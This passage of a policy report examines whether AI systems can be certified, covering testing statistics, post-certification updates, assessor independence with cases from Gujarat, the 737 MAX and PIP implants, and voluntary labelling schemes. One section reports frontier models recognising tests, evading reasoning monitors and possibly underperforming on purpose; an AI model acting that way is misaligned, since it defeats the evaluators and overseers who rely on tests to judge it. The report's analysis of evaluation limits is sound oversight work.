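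4. **Companies' incentives.** What leads a company to support certification, resist it or try to weaken it? If reputation and the fear of lawsuits are enough to make developers careful, the case for a government scheme shrinks.
5. **Borders.** Will other countries accept a certificate, and can any national scheme affect models developed abroad? A strict scheme may achieve little if buyers can simply download an uncertified foreign model, and a maker that needs a separate assessment in every market has more reason to oppose them all.

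## Can testing support a certificate for an AI system?

A test result supports a narrower claim than most buyers would assume. If an assessor runs 3,000 independent test conversations with the algebra tutor and finds no failures, the same calculation as for drug trials gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At a million conversations a day, there could still be up to about 1,000 failures daily.

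Ruling out rarer failures takes far more tests. The numbers of tests in the first four rows below come from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The last row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which is about certifying the reliability of computer programs.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without failure | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
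|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 a day |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

Kaur examined eight public test sets for AI models, and the largest had 2,100 items, too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 items. A model that passes all 520 could still fail once in 174 attempts.

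The tutor's pass mark of at least 995 referrals in 1,000 conversations is also less strict than it looks. A tutor that fails 1 per cent of the time, twice the rate the pass mark seems to allow, has about a 7 per cent chance of passing. To be 95 per cent confident that a tutor's true failure rate is below 0.5 per cent, the ministry would have to require at least 999 referrals in 1,000, and it would then reject many tutors that meet the standard.

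These calculations assume that the tests are independent. But testers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. If 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates and the results within each template have a correlation of only 0.1, they are equivalent to about 880 independent tests by Kaur's formula. A run with no failures then rules out a failure rate of about 1 in 290 or higher, instead of 1 in 1,000 or higher.

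The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Those questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the test sets match real attacks. If no test conversation contains slang, 3,000 clean results put no upper limit on how often the tutor misses warnings that pupils write in slang.

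Skilled testers who adapt their approach can learn more from fewer attempts. If a team can break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones, its failure to break a model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the assessor has to know how often the team succeeds, which means testing the team on models with known faults. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. A ministry could measure it with the deliberately faulty models used in the staged design's trial assessments.

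### Models that recognise a test

Assessors cannot assume that a frontier model will behave the same way in a test as in use, as they can with a kettle, because the model's written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that it seems to be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of this in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer reported.

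OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also accepts that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The problem persisted in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages from its system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

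An assessor might try to discard the tests that the model recognised. If 41 per cent of 3,000 clean tests were discarded, about 1,770 would remain, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 590. This works only if the model always mentions its suspicion. Transformer pointed out that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so the true rate of recognition may be higher. The assessor therefore can't tell which results to keep, and may not be able to claim any limit on the failure rate.

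A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested undermines some claims more than others. An AI tutor that recognises an algebra test still cannot solve equations that are beyond it, so its accuracy score remains roughly reliable. The damage is greatest to claims about how a model will act when it can break the rules unobserved. Tests for dangerous skills are also vulnerable, because a model can underperform on purpose.

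Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The tutor's assessor could similarly replay past lessons, with names removed. But a new product has no past lessons to replay, and a simulation may still contain clues that it is a test. Checking a sample of real conversations after certification avoids both problems, but it finds failures only after they have reached a pupil.

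### Products that change after certification

A test result applies to one version of a product, and the version can change even during the test. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. One of its tests asks the model for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. With OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, the model rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that the new configurations arrived on 6 November, seven days before the final report and eleven before public release.

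The testing was useful because it exposed a fault that OpenAI then fixed, but a certificate based on the October version would have been wrong about the model released in November. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared only 75 days after the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body can issue a certificate that lasts four years, which makes little sense for such a product unless the certificate lapses when the model changes.

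A short validity period is a partial remedy. If the tutor's maker updates it every month and the assessor retests it once a year, a fault introduced by an update will go unnoticed for about six months on average. Retesting after every update would find the fault sooner, but would give the maker more chances to pass by luck. A tutor that fails twice as often as the criterion allows, and has a 7 per cent chance of passing each test, would have about an even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The assessor should therefore count failed attempts and use new test conversations each time.

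Regulators of medical software have worked on this problem for longer. The FDA lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. As *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out, this is not blanket permission for software that learns autonomously, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

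Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the targets set for the original on sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version had to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

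A similar plan would have caught the algebra tutor's fault earlier. If the maker had agreed in advance that any new underlying model must pass the self-harm test before pupils use it, the version that referred only 960 pupils in 1,000 would not have been released.

Few makers have so far used the option to define changes in advance. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found approved plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4 per cent) authorised in the United States from 2023 to 2025. The FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024, so that figure may understate later interest, but the researchers thought unidentified barriers remained. One may be the difficulty of predicting changes. The EU's AI Act also lets makers define changes in advance but, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI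 Act*, does not specify how detailed the description must be.

### What Britain learned from the AI Airlock

Britain has been testing similar plans in the AI Airlock, a programme in which its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, works through regulatory problems with makers of AI devices. The pilot accepted four of 36 applicants, according to Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, took seven products from 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) draws on these seven cases. The companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, so the findings are more useful as a guide to what goes wrong than as measurements of the products.

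One participant was NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its plan covered changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring, and set out what evidence each change needed and who had to approve it. The same measures, such as the rate of invented statements, were used to monitor the tool in use and to decide whether a change could go ahead. A new version that missed a threshold was blocked. Replacing the underlying model could count as a minor or a major change, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned similarly.

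The MHRA concluded that nobody can judge a change by its technical type alone. Removing a doctor's confirmation step, for example, may greatly alter the risk even if the software stays the same. People's behaviour can also change without any software update. Participants in the Airlock's workshops observed that users may check an AI tool's output less carefully once it has proved reliable. If a certificate depends on teachers reading every alert from the AI tutor, the assessor needs to check whether they still do so a year later.

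British policy is moving in this direction. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare. The commission wanted regulators to monitor devices throughout their working lives and rely less on one-off assessments. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promised draft guidance by December on managing changes and announced the opening of a third phase of the Airlock, on monitoring after sale.

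### One model, many uses

General-purpose models have no defined set of uses, and the Airlock found that even a product built for one purpose can produce output outside it. Tortus AI makes software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, but isn't meant to suggest diagnoses. Without active guardrails, about 39 per cent of notes from real use showed some evidence of output beyond the product's purpose, compared with 20 per cent with guardrails.

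Laboratory tests were misleading about one of these guardrails, which was designed to stop people from manipulating the software. It worked well against simulated attacks but made no significant difference in real use, because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate anything. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings.

One remedy is to certify a narrow use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate that limits a system's probability of failure only for a defined range of inputs. Separate software has to flag anything outside that range. For example, the tutor's certificate might cover algebra lessons for twelve-year-olds, and the product would have to detect when a pupil starts using it as a counsellor. The Tortus figures suggest that such boundaries sometimes fail, so an assessor should test whether the product detects out-of-range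 use as well as how it performs in lessons.

Narrow certificates also miss risks that come from combining features or tools. Numan, a weight-management company in the Airlock, examined a conversational product with long-term memory, advice tailored to a health condition, and clinician-reviewed test results. Each feature might look low-risk alone, but workshop participants thought the combination made a wellness product look more like a medical device. Similarly, a school that connects three separately certified tools may end up with a system that nobody has assessed as a whole.

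### Harms with no agreed measure

A failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure, and even medicine sometimes lacks one. Octopath, another Airlock product, looks for dividing cells in images of tissue. It found 32 per cent more than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. An assessor who used the pathologists as the standard would have counted all the extra ones as errors. Eye2Gene, which helps identify inherited eye diseases, had a related problem because genetic tests are often inconclusive, which leaves the right answer unknown.

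The acceptable error rate can be just as contentious. Some of the Airlock's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they could not guarantee this themselves. Simply counting errors also gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrong dose, so participants suggested combining the frequency of errors with their severity.

Developmental harm to children is even harder to test for. DfE has standards for cognitive and emotional development, but no test comparable to chemical staining can confirm that a tutor has weakened a pupil's ability to concentrate. Assessors can measure substitutes, such as how often the tutor gives a hint before the full solution. As Kaur notes of medical trials, a substitute supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned. The ministry would have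 to find out whether pupils learn more when their tutors score well on hints. Until then, the certificate should say only that the tutor "gives hints first" and make no claim about learning.

### Certifying the developer or its argument instead

If AI products are too hard to test, a government could certify how a company manages them, which is more stable. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit its own work and have managers review the results. An outside auditor checks that it does. The certificate stays valid when a model is updated, and assessors can apply the standard across a company's whole range of products. Certification is also available internationally. In 2025 UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India as it decided which certification bodies to accredit.

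The FDA tested the idea of such a certificate for medical software in Pre-Cert, a pilot with nine software developers that ran from 2017 to 2022. It appraised each company's organisation to see whether a good appraisal could replace part of the review of its products. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reported that the appraisals were useful for understanding how companies develop and maintain software, especially when they included data on complaints, defects and withdrawn updates. Reading only the written procedures was less informative.

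But the appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and the FDA could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It decided the scheme was impractical under existing law. The pilot was limited because few devices were eligible and the early appraisals had no fixed criteria. Still, its result suggests that a process certificate can shorten a product test but should not replace it.

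A more ambitious option is to certify a written safety argument, often called a safety case. The developer claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. This can justify claims that sampling alone cannot. Suppose a model wrongly answers a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and a separate filter misses one bad answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in a million gets an answer past the filter, and the developer can support this figure with about 6,000 tests rather than three million.

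The calculation assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. If the same trick defeats both, the rate remains one in 1,000. SecureBio's experience also shows why an assessor should test each layer separately. Every variant with the full production safeguards always refused the screening-evasion requests, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed that the model itself rarely refused. A safety argument that counted on both layers would have been wrong. Assessors also have to look for dangers that the developer left out, which requires much the same expertise as the developer has.

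### What a certificate can claim now

Testing can support a certificate for a product if its use is narrow, assessors can recognise and count its failures, and the remaining failures would do little enough harm for a school or hospital to tolerate. Some diagnostic software already meets these conditions. Of the four product categories in England's plan, filtering tools are probably the easiest to certify this way, because an assessor can count what gets through. AI tutors meet the conditions for some claims but not for others.

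| Claim on the certificate | Can testing support it now? |
|---|---|
| "Version 4.2 alerts an adult in at least 99 per cent of conversations where a pupil mentions self-harm" | Yes, if the tests resemble real conversations and the certificate lapses after any change outside an agreed plan |
| "The developer follows ISO/IEC 42001" | Yes, but only as a claim about the developer's management |
| "Named testers attacked this model for three weeks and did not break its safeguards" | Yes, as a record of what happened |
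| "This model causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses" | No. Sampling would take about three billion realistic tests, and a safety argument would depend on unproven assumptions. |
| "This model behaves as well unobserved as it does in tests" | No, as long as models can recognise tests and assessors cannot reliably tell when they do |
| "This tutor does no lasting harm to children's development" | No. Researchers would need an agreed measure and years of observation. |
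| "This model is safe for any use" | No |

For frontier models, tests give a government better grounds for refusing a release than for declaring a model safe. If testers can repeatedly get a model to help with a biological weapon, they have shown that the danger exists, however many other tests the model passes. If they can't, the model may be safe, or they may have missed a request that would have worked. An approval authority could reasonably block a model when testers succeed, but when it approves one, it should certify only that named testers, with a stated amount of time and access, found no reason to block the release.

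## Can the assessors be trusted?

A certificate that names its testers is only as reliable as those testers. In most schemes the maker chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that fails a product may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. California's independence rules forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different assessor next time.

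Letting makers choose their assessors weakens certification even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors each mistakenly pass an unsafe AI tutor 20 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A maker that can try each in turn until one passes its tutor has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting a certificate. If the ministry picked the assessor and allowed no second attempt elsewhere, the chance would be 20 per cent.

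A public agency doesn't need the maker's business, but it has trouble hiring. In 2025 Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff, a large team by government standards, and advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. AISI's American counterpart started with less, since Congress set aside at most $10 million for it in 2024. An agency also sees mostly what companies choose to show it, and politicians can change its leaders and its purpose. The Trump administration renamed the American office CAISI in 2025, dropping "safety" from its title. The following April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI would get a new director.

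### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep paid assessors honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing the terms on which auditors worked would make their reports more truthful.

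The old system already had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. When independent engineers measured the same pollutants, they found that 29 per cent of audits had falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract the board's attention.

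Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the terms for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing their visits.
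- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the new terms, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and were more truthful under the new terms, so better auditors do not explain the result. Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group than in the other. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them.

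Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Higher pay alone probably achieved little. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000. A typical auditor would have earned more by taking the higher pay and still skipping measurements, unless the repeat checks made that risky. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own. The rules on rotation and decertification applied to both groups, which suggests that such rules do little when nobody checks the auditors' work.

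A scheme for AI tutors could copy most of this. England's plan already has suppliers paying fees, so the Department for Education could collect the money in a fund and assign the assessors itself. If an assessment costs £20,000, repeating one in five would add an average of £4,000 to the cost of each. If an assessor faked ten assessments, the chance of at least one being repeated would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent.

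### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors came from outside the plants they audited. In American aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because they know the aircraft and the agency has too few engineers. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

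The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, and they reported to it directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its own managers. By 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 people in this unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. The 737 MAX passed through this system as follows:

1. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without any action by the pilot.
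2. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor could now set it off.
3. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know about the change. It agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group.
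4. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board.
5. The FAA issued a warning to pilots. Its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

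People who knew about the danger did not have to tell the FAA. This explains the failure better than delegation alone, because American flying had become very safe while the agency relied on delegation. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew of the result and did not pass it on, and apparently no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived potential undue pressure.

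Meanwhile, Congress was pressing the FAA to delegate more. A law that took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash required the agency to make full use of its power to delegate. At the same time, the FAA was short of staff and dependent on the company's account.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each company representative, and a manager who interferes with one can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. The reform has helped only partly. An expert panel ordered by Congress found in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers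 fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still use pay and redundancy rankings against a representative.

### The implants that nobody opened

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 or more women. It had a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP told its assessor that it used approved medical silicone, but it filled most of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

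TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial gel and the paperwork. It never had an implant tested or examined the company's business records. The purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for its output. Surgeons eventually noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. France's medicines agency inspected the factory in March 2010, found the gel and took the implants off the market. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

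TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim of the fraud, and courts have disagreed about its responsibility. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In another case in 2020, the same court held that notified bodies could in principle owe patients damages. The Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

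The fault lay in the inspection rule, which allowed surprise visits but didn't require them. The European Commission recommended regular unannounced audits in 2013, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required them at least once every five years, with tests on product samples. Notified bodies must also pass a joint assessment by experts from the Commission and several countries. However, the stricter rules reduced the supply of assessors. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when the regulation took full effect in May 2021, compared with roughly 80 a decade earlier. The EU later gave manufacturers several more years to recertify older devices.

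The AI Act applies only part of this lesson. It requires notified bodies to periodically audit a maker's quality management but doesn't specify that any audits must be unannounced.

### Assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House accord, which includes an outside auditor.

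Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six people and that the company could not veto their findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

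The table compares three of these arrangements. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Access | Right to publish | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Its own risk assessments, without a company veto | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether they affected its findings |
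| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records, and some of the researchers | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | One report, over which Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

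METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one very large training run, and within it METR would set its own priorities.

Direct payment is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Its donors include foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI, and it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire is closer to its client, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

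An assessor that takes no fee still depends on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, relied on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with an unqualified no. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with a few of those employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is more serious, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

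Even so, METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as the review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

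Sixteen days earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to an assessor's independence.

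OpenAI's arrangements have some of the weaknesses that did harm at PIP and Boeing. TÜV Rheinland never looked at the records PIP kept for its own use. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. Boeing's engineers reported to the FAA through their own company. Similarly, if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

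OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It has also shaped what assessors examine by publishing four areas and seven principles for them, including time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company's own safety tests are poor.

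### Which safeguards to require

The table lists safeguards that follow from these cases and applies each to the algebra tutor.

| Safeguard | Support | For the algebra tutor |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme owner assigns the assessor and pays it from a common fund | Experiment, as part of a package | Makers pay the ministry, which draws an assessor by lot |
| Independent teams repeat a random share of the work | Experiment, as part of a package | A second assessor repeats one assessment in five |
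| Accurate assessors earn more | Experiment, as part of a package, with weaker evidence of a separate effect | The fee rises when repeat results match |
| Assessors inspect the real product and the raw records without notice | The PIP case, though Gujarat's repeat visits were also unannounced | The assessor buys an ordinary subscription and reads the complaints log |
| Makers report important changes and bad test results | The 737 MAX case | The ministry hears about a new underlying model before pupils use it |
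| Insiders can speak to the authority without their managers' consent | The 737 MAX case | An engineer can telephone the ministry |
| The authority can redo some of the work itself | The 737 MAX case | The ministry keeps at least one testing team |
| The assessor can publish, and a public authority sees the full text | Reasoning from the AI companies' redactions, with no test so far | The ministry receives everything the maker wants left out |

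Individual cases are weaker evidence than the experiment because investigators look for a cause after a disaster and rarely study companies that operated under the same rules without a disaster. Surprise visits would probably have exposed PIP, but nobody has measured how many other frauds they prevent. The experiment also has limits, since it lasted two years in two regions of one Indian state, and its auditors knew that the regulator punished the worst polluters.

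Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own assessors for frontier models, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. A government could choose the assessors instead, even with only a handful of qualified organisations. It could also require companies to give it the unredacted reports. Transluce's full findings currently go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

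Gujarat's repeat checks would be much harder to copy for AI. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar figures for sulphur dioxide, but no instrument measures the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, describes the science of that risk as nascent in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A repeat check could confirm that an assessor ran the tests it reported. To learn whether the assessor was right to call the risk low, an authority would need a second team to study the same unredacted evidence and explain where it disagrees.

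## Do voluntary schemes spread and become binding?

Even honest assessors with good tests achieve little if few makers apply to them. The five-step design for AI tutors assumes that a voluntary scheme will attract enough makers to be worth tightening, and that the government will then tighten it. Malta's programme attracted too few makers, but one failure is little evidence. Four other schemes began as voluntary labels or certificates, and a fifth, New York City's law on hiring software, was compulsory from the start. These five provide some evidence about what makes a scheme spread and whether its spread does any good.

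### Singapore's label for connected devices

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020 for internet-connected home devices, such as routers, cameras and smart lights. The label has four levels. For Levels 1 and 2, the maker declares that its product meets the criteria and sends the agency supporting documents. Levels 3 and 4 add tests by an approved laboratory, and at Level 4 the laboratory tries to break into the device.

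The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore waived application fees until October 2021, according to its slides. From April 2021, home routers had to meet Level 1 of the otherwise voluntary scheme before they could be sold in Singapore. The case for compulsion was stronger for routers than for smart lamps, because a hacked router can expose every other device in the house.

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned the label, according to MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)*. The agency's public register, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, listed 516 at about that time. Labels last three years, so those of most of the missing products have probably expired. Some makers go beyond the legal minimum. For example, an Asus router added to the register on 12 February held Level 2, although Asus may have expected a stricter rule.

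Level 1 covers unique default passwords, software updates and a process for handling reported vulnerabilities. MDDI judged that Level 1 no longer protects homes against attacks on weak encryption, authentication or storage, so routers will have to reach Level 2. The agency is exploring the same rule for internet-connected cameras, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Outlines Wholistic Plan to Strengthen Cybersecurity Framework*.

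Singapore's scheme is the closest of the five to the staged approach, but its stages came in a different order. Singapore made the label compulsory for routers about six months after launch, before it could have learned much from volunteers. It then took nearly five years to decide to raise the required level.

The scheme's effect on security is much less clear than its spread. Its managers told Cybersecurity Magazine that they track the number of labelled products, movement towards higher levels and consumers' awareness of the label. All three could rise without any fall in the number of cameras hacked.

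### An American label without products

The US Cyber Trust Mark covers much the same devices and is voluntary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the program's rules in March 2024. Private "label administrators" would certify products. One of them would lead the others and recommend standards and test procedures. The label would carry a QR code linking to details such as how long the maker will supply security updates.

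As of December 2026 no certified product has reached the shops. Most of the delay comes from trouble with the administrators:

- In December 2024 the FCC conditionally chose a group of administrators, with the testing company UL Solutions as leader.
- In June 2025 it paused the programme over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, as Neenan (2026) reported.
- CTIA Certification, which belongs to the wireless industry's trade association, withdrew as an administrator that August, according to an FCC notice. UL stepped down on 19 December.
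- On 13 April 2026 the FCC named a new leader, the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit that certifies connected devices.
- On 27 October the FCC proposed that makers renew their certification every three years, with more frequent checks possible for baby monitors, security cameras and children's products. The public can comment until 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

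FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who is in charge of the Cyber Trust Mark rollout, hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

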